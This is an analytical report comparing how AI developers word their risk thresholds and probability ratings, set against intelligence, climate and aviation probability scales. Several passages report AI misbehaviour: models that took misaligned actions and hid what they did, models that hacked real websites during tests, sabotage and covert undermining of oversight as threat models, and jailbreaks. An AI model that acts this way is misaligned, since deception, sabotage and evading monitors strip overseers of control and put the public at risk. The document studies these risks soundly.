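xAI's wording in 2025 added a further judgement. The company said it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under that wording a risk can be large and still justified, if the company believes the benefits are larger. The decision to keep a system running would therefore give no upper limit on its danger.

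Anthropic has moved away from the word "acceptable". In the May 2025 version of its policy it promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but it now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety. It expects to meet this standard itself for known chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by its models, but says it cannot guarantee this. OpenAI is heading in a similar direction. In September it said it was building towards safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough.

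If developers published their arguments, readers could compare them and see, for example, that one company relies on its model's inability to do harm and another on filters that block harmful requests. But "strong" is no better defined than "acceptable", and two developers could set very different standards for it.

### "Cannot rule out", "may meet" and "meets"

OpenAI described whether Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in three ways: "cannot rule out" on 7 August, "may meet" on 18 August and "We now believe Astra meets" on 1 September. It attributed the last change to more evidence and further tests. These phrases describe how well supported a judgement is, so the sequence does not show that Astra became more dangerous during August.

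In an OpenAI document, "cannot rule out" signals extra precautions more clearly than it signals a probability. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra, requiring monitoring from 7 August whenever anyone ran the model with tools. By 18 August it required its strictest security for work involving Astra because the model *might* be Critical.

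The phrase is harder to compare between companies, because its meaning depends on how much proof each one demands. Suppose two developers each think there is a 3% chance that their model has reached a threshold. To rule this out, one must be 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, and the other must be 99% sure. The first will announce that it has ruled the threshold out. The second will announce that it cannot, which sounds more worrying even though both estimate the same risk and the second is more cautious.

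The quality and amount of testing also affect what a developer concludes about a model. A developer with poor tests may be unable to rule out much, even for a weak model, and one that tests too little may never find evidence that would raise a doubt. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by treating the ability it finds in one round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

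Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out" this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It then published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

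Both companies responded to uncertainty with extra work, but only OpenAI's model carried the warning. The thresholds concern different abilities, so the cases are not a direct test of the companies' caution. Still, someone who saw only "cannot rule out" and "does not cross" could easily overestimate how much the evidence behind them differed.

### Test scores and pass marks

A few developers, notably xAI and Magic, state some commitments as numerical scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing models. A score is the easiest kind of commitment for an outsider to check, if the test is available.

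xAI shows why that matters. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. The SaferAI graders noted that Grok 4, a model xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could point this out because xAI had published definite thresholds. Had the draft said only "significant cyber capability", the company could have replied that Grok 4's abilities were not significant.

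A pass mark given as a percentage refers to a share of test questions, not a probability of harm. Suppose a developer promises new safeguards once a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, and its latest model scores 55%. That score doesn't give the chance of an attack or the share of attackers who would succeed with the model's help. How much a higher score adds to the danger depends on what is stopping attackers. A rise of a few points could matter a great deal if the missing knowledge was their last obstacle, but even a rise to 90% could have little effect if their main obstacle is laboratory skill.

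OpenAI draws a similar distinction. It sets in advance the performance levels that indicate a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. A low score on some of its tests can help rule that out, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. To get from a test score to a probability of harm, the company has to infer a real-world ability from the score, and then a likelihood of harm from that ability.

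The SaferAI graders suggest that a developer could require that jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's protections, succeed less than 1% of the time. None of the twelve frameworks contained such a limit. It would be a real improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. Someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that blocked the attacker's account after five failures would cut this to about 5%, unless the attacker could open new accounts. Readers would learn much more from the limit if the developer also stated how many attempts it assumed.

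### How twelve developers' frameworks scored

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt to compare frameworks on a common scale. Its graders used 65 criteria in four areas: how a developer identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and who oversees the decisions. The areas count equally, but within each, the graders gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

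The graders marked each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, for 780 marks in all. They gave 0% if a developer did not mention the practice, 50% if it described the practice reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary detail. They gave higher marks for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher marked the first three areas and another marked oversight, then two more checked the results for consistency.

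Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly by design, because the graders compared a new industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods.

Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Developers did much better on describing the harms they wanted to prevent, with Meta earning 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. Scores were much lower for attaching a probability to the harm. Meta received 10% for hoping that its work would encourage the "quantification of risks and benefits", and OpenAI received 10% because it defined severe harm in deaths and dollars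 but didn't say how likely a harm it would accept. No developer described a process for choosing its tolerance.

A company that combined all its peers' best practices would score 54% overall, but 75% for oversight and only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes risk tolerance. A developer could copy a better oversight structure from its peers, but would find no good example among these twelve of how to state a risk tolerance.

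A company's overall rank is a poor guide to how easily its risk statements can be compared. Cohere came last but rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, which is closer to a risk statement than most of the wording in the table. NVIDIA, also below the median, scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". Both companies lost marks on matters such as security and oversight, which have little to do with how they express probability.

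The graders found that some developers' commitments became weaker or less specific when they revised their frameworks, and that the reasons were not always clear. They argued that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a log, which records at least one change that made the wording more precise. The February 2026 wording of one threshold could have meant a doubling of either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Doubling productivity need not double the pace of progress, so the two readings would have set different thresholds.

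The graders assessed what each company had written, not how safe its models are. A company's practice may be better or worse than its framework. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising in its framework to share test results. The marks also do not measure whether a commitment is adequate, so a developer could earn a high mark for a clearly defined threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

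Small differences in SaferAI's ranking mean little. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI graders acknowledge that reasonable people could mark the same passage differently, and they published their reasons for every mark so that others could check them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

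The two top scores are now out of date as well. The graders scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI has since added its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it uses a much lower severity figure and states that it estimates probabilities of harm. That might earn a higher score for risk analysis, but OpenAI has still not said what probability it would accept.

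## How one company's risk ratings changed from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has rated one danger repeatedly in similar words, which makes it a good test of whether readers can compare a single company's ratings over time. Anthropic called this danger "sabotage" in February 2026 and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. It rated the danger "very low", with varying qualifiers, from October 2025 to April 2026, then raised the rating to "low" in August. The models, the definition of the event and the evidence also changed over those months.

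| Published | Models | Event | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Misaligned autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026, Risk Report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, deliberate or inadvertent, that raises the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026, update | Claude Mythos Preview | Seriously harmful actions caused by misalignment | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
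| August 2026, Risk Report | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Misalignment that raises the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" | "Low" |
| September 2026, system card | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Catastrophic harm" from alignment risks | "Low rather than very low" |

### Changes in wording, models and definitions

Three versions of the October rating came out on the same day. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in the pilot report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "not fully negligible" in the web summary, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave Anthropic's conclusion as "very low but not negligible", the phrase that Anthropic used in February. All three phrases described the same conclusion, so the absence of "completely" in February doesn't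 show that the risk had grown.

METR explained that the phrase meant the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. This helps define the event but not its probability, since "significant" is as vague as "very low".

The April rating is more useful because Anthropic compared the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with earlier ones. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had hidden what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this tendency made serious harm significantly more likely, but it rated the overall risk "higher than for previous models". Readers could tell that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not how likely harm was before or after the change.

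A reader relying only on the likelihood terms would have misdated the big increase in ability. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the August report on his blog thezvi, notes Anthropic's view that ability rose more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than from Mythos 5 to Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The larger increase came before the April rating, which was still "very low", and the term changed only in August, after the smaller one. Either "very low" covers such a wide range of risk that a big increase in ability can leave the rating unchanged, or Anthropic thought that other evidence and its safeguards made up for most of the increase.

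The event being rated also changed. The February definition of sabotage referred to "catastrophic outcomes" and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August definition refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", which seems to be a lower threshold, but it excludes honest mistakes and careless code. A lower threshold would make the event more likely, while excluding mistakes makes it less likely, so the net effect is unclear. Anthropic nevertheless treats the ratings as comparable. In its system card of 1 September, the company wrote that it "now" assessed the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low".

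The risk changed more slowly than the reports' publication dates suggest. The pilot report came out on 28 October 2025 but described the risk in early summer, using evidence up to 20 August. The later report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. The reports describe situations about a year apart, although they were published nine and a half months apart.

In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage with severe effects would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did. Such sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, though the likelihood would still depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. By August, Claude Opus 4.8 was checking changes to Anthropic's code, and Mowshowitz inferred that people no longer did most of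 the internal code review. If he is right, Anthropic had moved some way towards the second situation, which would be a reason to raise the rating even without any incidents.

### "Low" and "very low" for automated research

In its February report, Anthropic described the risk from automated research as both "very low" and "low". In a table of four ratings, it rated that risk "very low" and only the risk from novel weapons "low". Just below the table, it wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models".

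Both can be true if "low" is a broad term that includes "very low". In the table, though, the two are separate levels. A reader has to know which sense applies before concluding that a later "low" is an increase.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's implications for cybersecurity, the rating for automated research "stays at" low, with less conviction than before. Mowshowitz also gives the August rating as "low", with less confidence. However, the February table gave a rating one level lower, "very low", and METR, which reviewed the February section on automated research, took its conclusion to be "very low" too. Most likely, the term did change, and ai.rud.is compared August with the February summary sentence rather than the table. But if Anthropic was using "low" in its broad sense again, the risk may be no higher than it was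 in February.

A test score shows the trend more clearly. Anthropic measured how often its models could find the underlying cause of real technical problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. These scores do not give a probability of catastrophe, but if the next report includes a score on the same test, readers will know how much of the gap to 85% remains.

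### A February rating revised in August

In August, Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low" because of a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some conversations with outside contractors. Mowshowitz puts the number at about 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people. The main worry was that other such gaps might exist.

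When Anthropic set the original rating, it therefore counted a safeguard that was missing from part of the traffic. The danger from this gap ended in April, but Anthropic did not publish a higher rating until August, when it disclosed the problem.

The August rating for known weapons was "low", which is higher than the rating published in February but the same as the revised February rating. The revised rating is the better one to compare against. Overall, one, two or three of the four ratings rose, depending on which February wording is used for known weapons and automated research.

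Anthropic was still right to revise the February rating, because otherwise the record would have shown a rise in risk during 2026 that did not happen.

### A higher rating because of greater uncertainty

In its September system card, Anthropic attributed its higher misalignment rating to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than to a conclusion that its models were more dangerous. In the August report, it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gave readers a simpler message, that the most serious risks were still low but not as low as before.

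According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past tests, prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents matter mainly because much of Anthropic's case for a low rating depends on noticing when a model misbehaves. Missing some misbehaviour weakens that case, even if no catastrophe was close. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, which involved Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute.

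Lower confidence does not have to change a probability of 50%, as with the tennis match between two unknown players. But a very small probability can rise much further than it can fall, so doubts about the argument behind it usually raise it.

Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it is not. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.01% plus 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%. If confidence falls to 90%, the overall risk is about 0.51%, more than eight times as high. It rises even though the risk if the argument is sound is still 0.01% and nobody has found evidence that the models are more dangerous.

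This is the best argument for Anthropic's change. A regulator deciding how closely to watch a company needs a figure that allows for the company being wrong. Changing the rating also works better in practice than adding a qualifier, because news reports tend to drop qualifiers. Mowshowitz agreed with the change. He thought the doubts justified "low" even for someone who accepted every step of Anthropic's argument, and he was inclined to call the risk "medium" himself.

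However, readers can no longer tell whether a change in the rating reflects a change in the estimated risk or in the uncertainty around it. Suppose Anthropic investigates the incidents, finds nothing worrying and returns to "very low" next year. The best estimate of the danger from its models could still have risen, if the investigation removed more doubt than the new models added risk.

A rating raised out of caution is also hard to compare with another company's best estimate. One developer might call a risk "low" because it thinks the probability is 0.5%. Another might think the probability is 0.05% but choose the same word as a precaution.

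Anthropic has elsewhere been clearer by reporting risk and uncertainty separately. In February it described novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, according to Mowshowitz, it rated automated research "low" and separately reported that it was less confident than before. It could have described misalignment as "very low on our best estimate, but low once we allow for doubts about our evidence", which would have given readers both the warning and the reason for it.

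### Multiplying ratings together

In the August report Anthropic also tried to show how its misalignment rating follows from smaller judgements. It defined the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment after allowing for safeguards, and divided it into parts that add up:

total risk = risk through the eight listed routes + risk through other routes + risk from engineered misalignment

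The eight routes are the same as in February, apart from small wording changes. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system has caused on purpose, and all other misalignment is "naturally emerging".

Anthropic then divided the risk through the eight routes according to the kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplied three factors:

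expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

If a kind of misalignment had a 10% chance of occurring and would cause 1,000 deaths, and the safeguards failed to prevent 5% of that harm, the expected harm would be 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.05, or five deaths. Anthropic rated these factors in words instead of numbers. The table below gives its ratings, with a dash where Mowshowitz's account contains no separate rating.

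| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | – | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | – | Low, with less confidence | Low |

The breakdown makes it easier for readers to say which part they disagree with. Mowshowitz objected to "somewhat low" in the second row. He argued that if misalignment is pervasive in a model and Anthropic still hasn't detected it, Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm. If he is right and the harm would be severe, the low total for that row depends almost entirely on the probability being "very low".

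Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's rating for one risk did not fit its rating for the total. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than any one of them. The total must therefore be at least "low", yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". These ratings are compatible only if "low" again includes "very low". Mowshowitz did not think "very low", "low" or "medium" had strict definitions that could settle the matter. Anthropic had defined several kinds of misalignment in detail, but not the terms it used for their likelihood.

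Multiplication makes the lack of definitions more serious. "Low" describes a quantity of harm in one column and a fraction in another, so the harm must first be expressed as a share of some worst case, which puts every factor between 0 and 1. If "low" can then mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of three "low" factors could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold range from factors that each vary only tenfold.

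Extreme results are less likely than middling ones, because they require all three factors to lie at the same end of their ranges. If the factors were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of possible results would span a factor of about 46. That range is still far too wide for a reader to tell whether three "low" factors make a "low" risk or a "very low" one.

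However, the factors are probably not independent. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Suppose a risk is estimated by multiplying three factors. There is a 95% chance that the central claim is true and each factor is 1%, and a 5% chance that it is false and each factor is 30%. Each factor averages 2.45%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 1 in 68,000. But the correct calculation multiplies the factors within each case and then takes the weighted average of the results, which gives about 1 in 740. Rating each factor separately and combining the ratings would therefore make the risk look about 90 times smaller than it is. Assessors can avoid this error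 by asking how large each factor would be if the central claim were false. Mowshowitz's objection to "somewhat low" is partly that Anthropic did not do this thoroughly enough.

For novel weapons, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the chance of a given well-resourced group making an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance of an attempt succeeding at 1% to 10%, and the chance of the weapon then being used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall estimates were ten times higher at both ends, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. About ten such groups would explain the difference, but Mowshowitz could not tell how many Anthropic had in mind.

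The overall range is 400-fold, so these numbers are imprecise, but they are easier to dispute in specific terms than a rating of "low". Mowshowitz, for example, thought the estimated chance of an attempt was too low if the groups included large nations that expected to succeed. He also asked whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much help AI gives.

### METR's reviews and a survey of 16 staff

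METR's reviews show that an outsider can accept a rating while rejecting the evidence for it. METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in the February version, although more analysis would have helped in places.

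In May, METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also exists in two versions, because METR again expected Anthropic to revise its text. A rating can stay the same while the argument supporting it changes, so anyone who cites the rating as evidence should say which version they read.

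METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with it based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability under 50%. Someone who thought the probability was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. A 40% risk is not very low, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have established the rating.

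The answers were not unanimous at first. Five respondents, nearly a third of the sample, changed their answers, which suggests that the question was unclear or that opinions were less settled than the final count implied. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a certain view, up to about 17% of all employees could still hold it, at 95% confidence. METR recommended a larger sample, a different framing of the questions and finer answer options, such as "under 1%". That option would separate someone whose estimate is 0.1% from someone whose estimate is 40%. It would not ensure that either estimate is right, and METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

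METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from partial automation. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of a research project almost instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed. The project would then take a fifth of the time. Evidence that a model cannot replace researchers therefore does not rule out that it could greatly speed up research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports that it had done so. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it. METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and by the time METR published its review in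 May, Anthropic had already assessed the much more capable Mythos Preview.

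## Standard scales of probability words, and how people read them

Anthropic has not said what probability "very low" stands for, and it has used "low" both as a separate rating and as a broader one that includes "very low". A verbal scale, which gives each likelihood term a stated range of probabilities, would settle both points. American and British intelligence analysts use such scales, and so do the UN's climate reports. However, the lowest terms on these scales cover everything below about 1% or 5%, so they are less useful for catastrophic risks.

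### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's journal, that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

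Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so they had agreed on a phrase but not on a probability. The same could happen at an AI company whose assessors disagree, as Anthropic's did about automated research.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. They first assigned odds to each of 11 phrases, but soon abandoned that version because their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. For the second chart, they started with the numbers and used only five steps, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

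The chart leaves out "possible". Kent reserved the word for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban modifying it with words such as "serious" and "distinct". OpenAI uses "cannot rule out" in a similar way. Kent's rule would allow that phrase, provided that readers understood that it gave no odds.

Kent also noticed that "could" has two meanings. "The Soviets could develop this radar" may mean that they might do it or only that they have the ability. Developers' statements about what a model "could" do have the same ambiguity.

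Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss his intended meaning however carefully he wrote, which Kent admitted. Other parts of the intelligence services had their own vocabularies. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". AI developers could create the same confusion if each published a different scale using the same words.

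Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary. When the CIA republished his essay, it wrote that his efforts to put numbers on such judgements "did not prevail".

### The scales now in use

American intelligence agencies came under pressure to be clearer after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Iraq estimate was one of several that contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to the National Intelligence University, a US government college. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of how well the agencies expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the agencies received a common directive on analytic standards, known as ICD 203.

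The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into seven ranges and provides two sets of terms, each with one term per range. Analysts must use one of the sets when they express a likelihood, and if they mix the two, they must explain that both express the same probabilities.

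The British equivalent is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says the yardstick uses words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Analysts may use other terms, but the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* says they should explain what those terms mean.

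The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has the best-known scientific scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven main terms and allows a few others, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0% to 5%. The table compares Kent's chart with the three modern scales and shows each of Kent's central figures, with its margin, as a range.

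| Kent, 1964 | ODNI, ICD 203 | UK Government, PHIA yardstick | Mastrandrea and colleagues, IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
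| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

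A risk of 15% is "very unlikely" on the American scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. A developer that adopted standard terms would therefore have to say which scale it was using.

The scales also differ in structure. The American ranges meet at their edges, so a change of term normally means the estimate has moved into a different range. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to decide whether to call it "remote" or "highly unlikely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely" all at once.

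Anthropic's use of "low" to include "very low" would be legitimate on a scale like the IPCC's, where terms overlap. But overlapping terms make it harder to follow a risk over time. If a company rated a risk "very unlikely" one year and "unlikely" the next, its estimate could have risen from 2% to 20%, or stayed at 2% while the company chose a less specific term. The American structure suits repeated ratings better, although a move from 4.9% to 5.1% changes the term while a move from 5.1% to 19% does not.

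### Separate ratings of confidence

All three modern systems separate confidence from likelihood. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident.

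IPCC authors first judge how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, then combine these judgements into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". These levels are not probabilities. Authors should normally state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should describe the evidence and the disagreement instead.

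Anthropic's February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", would probably fail this test. An IPCC author in the same position might write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. That would be candid, but a regulator would have to act without an estimate, so the IPCC's caution may suit scientific findings better than decisions about releasing a model.

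Even trained authors find it difficult to separate confidence from likelihood. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the two scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between them remain unclear.

### Where "very low" would fall

"Very low" is not a likelihood term on any of these scales. The IPCC uses the phrase for confidence, so a climate scientist could take a "very low" rating to mean that the evidence was poor. The closest likelihood terms are "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely", which could mean a probability as high as 10% for the IPCC and 20% for the intelligence agencies. Anthropic very probably would not call a 20% chance of a catastrophe "very low".

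The bottom of each scale might be a better match. The lowest American and British terms cover probabilities up to 5%, and the IPCC's covers those up to 1%, the same cut-off as METR's suggested survey option of "under 1%". But these ranges are still very wide for a catastrophe. Suppose one developer's models have a 0.5% chance of causing ten million deaths and another's have a 0.0005% chance. Both risks are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, but the expected deaths are 50,000 and 50.

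Strictly, the American scale has no term for the second developer's risk, because its lowest range begins at 1%. This limit is sensible for analysts judging questions such as whether a government will fall this year, because they seldom have the evidence to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

The British government uses smaller probabilities when it plans for disasters. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the National Risk Assessment includes hazards such as floods and accidents only if they have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. That cut-off is a thousandth of the top of the yardstick's lowest range.

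For deliberate threats, the cut-off is credible intelligence that someone has the intent and ability to carry out an attack. Officials then weigh that intent and ability against how vulnerable the targets are, and use the PHIA yardstick to produce a percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The percentage lets them plot attacks on the same chart as accidents. An AI developer could do the same for misuse and sabotage, although its figures would depend heavily on judgements about the attackers.

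### Why aviation can go lower

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, defines four terms by how often a failure is expected over the working lives of aircraft of one type. A "probable" failure is expected to happen at least once to each aircraft. A "remote" failure may happen several times across a number of aircraft, and an "extremely remote" one a few times across the whole fleet. An "extremely improbable" failure is not expected to happen to any of them. Failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be extremely improbable.

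*AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopaedia article on the original guidance, gives upper limits for these terms. They are 1 in a billion per flight-hour for "extremely improbable" (the limit mentioned earlier), 1 in 10 million for "extremely remote" and 1 in 100,000 for "remote".

The verbal and numerical definitions are reasonably consistent. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. A failure at the upper limit of "extremely improbable" would have about a 7% chance of happening during those hours.

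Regulators derived the limit from accident records. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flying hours, and about 10% of them involved aircraft systems, according to Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments*. That gave about four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators set a target of fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 possible failures could cause such an accident in a typical large aircraft. Dividing the target equally among those failures gave each a limit of 1 in a billion per hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European guidance, also sets out this calculation.

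"Extremely improbable" therefore describes one type of failure, not the safety of the whole aircraft. In the invented fleet, 100 types of failure, each exactly at the limit, would together cause seven or eight accidents. Similarly, if an AI company rates its risks one at a time, no single rating describes its total risk.

Nobody can confirm a rate of 1 in a billion by watching one type of aircraft, because the 1,000 aircraft in the example would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can observe. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 50,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 2.5 billion. This works only if the pumps are independent. If engineers cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however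 improbable it is.

AI developers do not have comparable failure rates for their models and safeguards. They also have to consider attackers, who look for the conditions in which a safeguard fails. The FAA requires engineers to consider outside events such as storms and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. The FAA also makes an exception for some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors affect an evacuation to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead.

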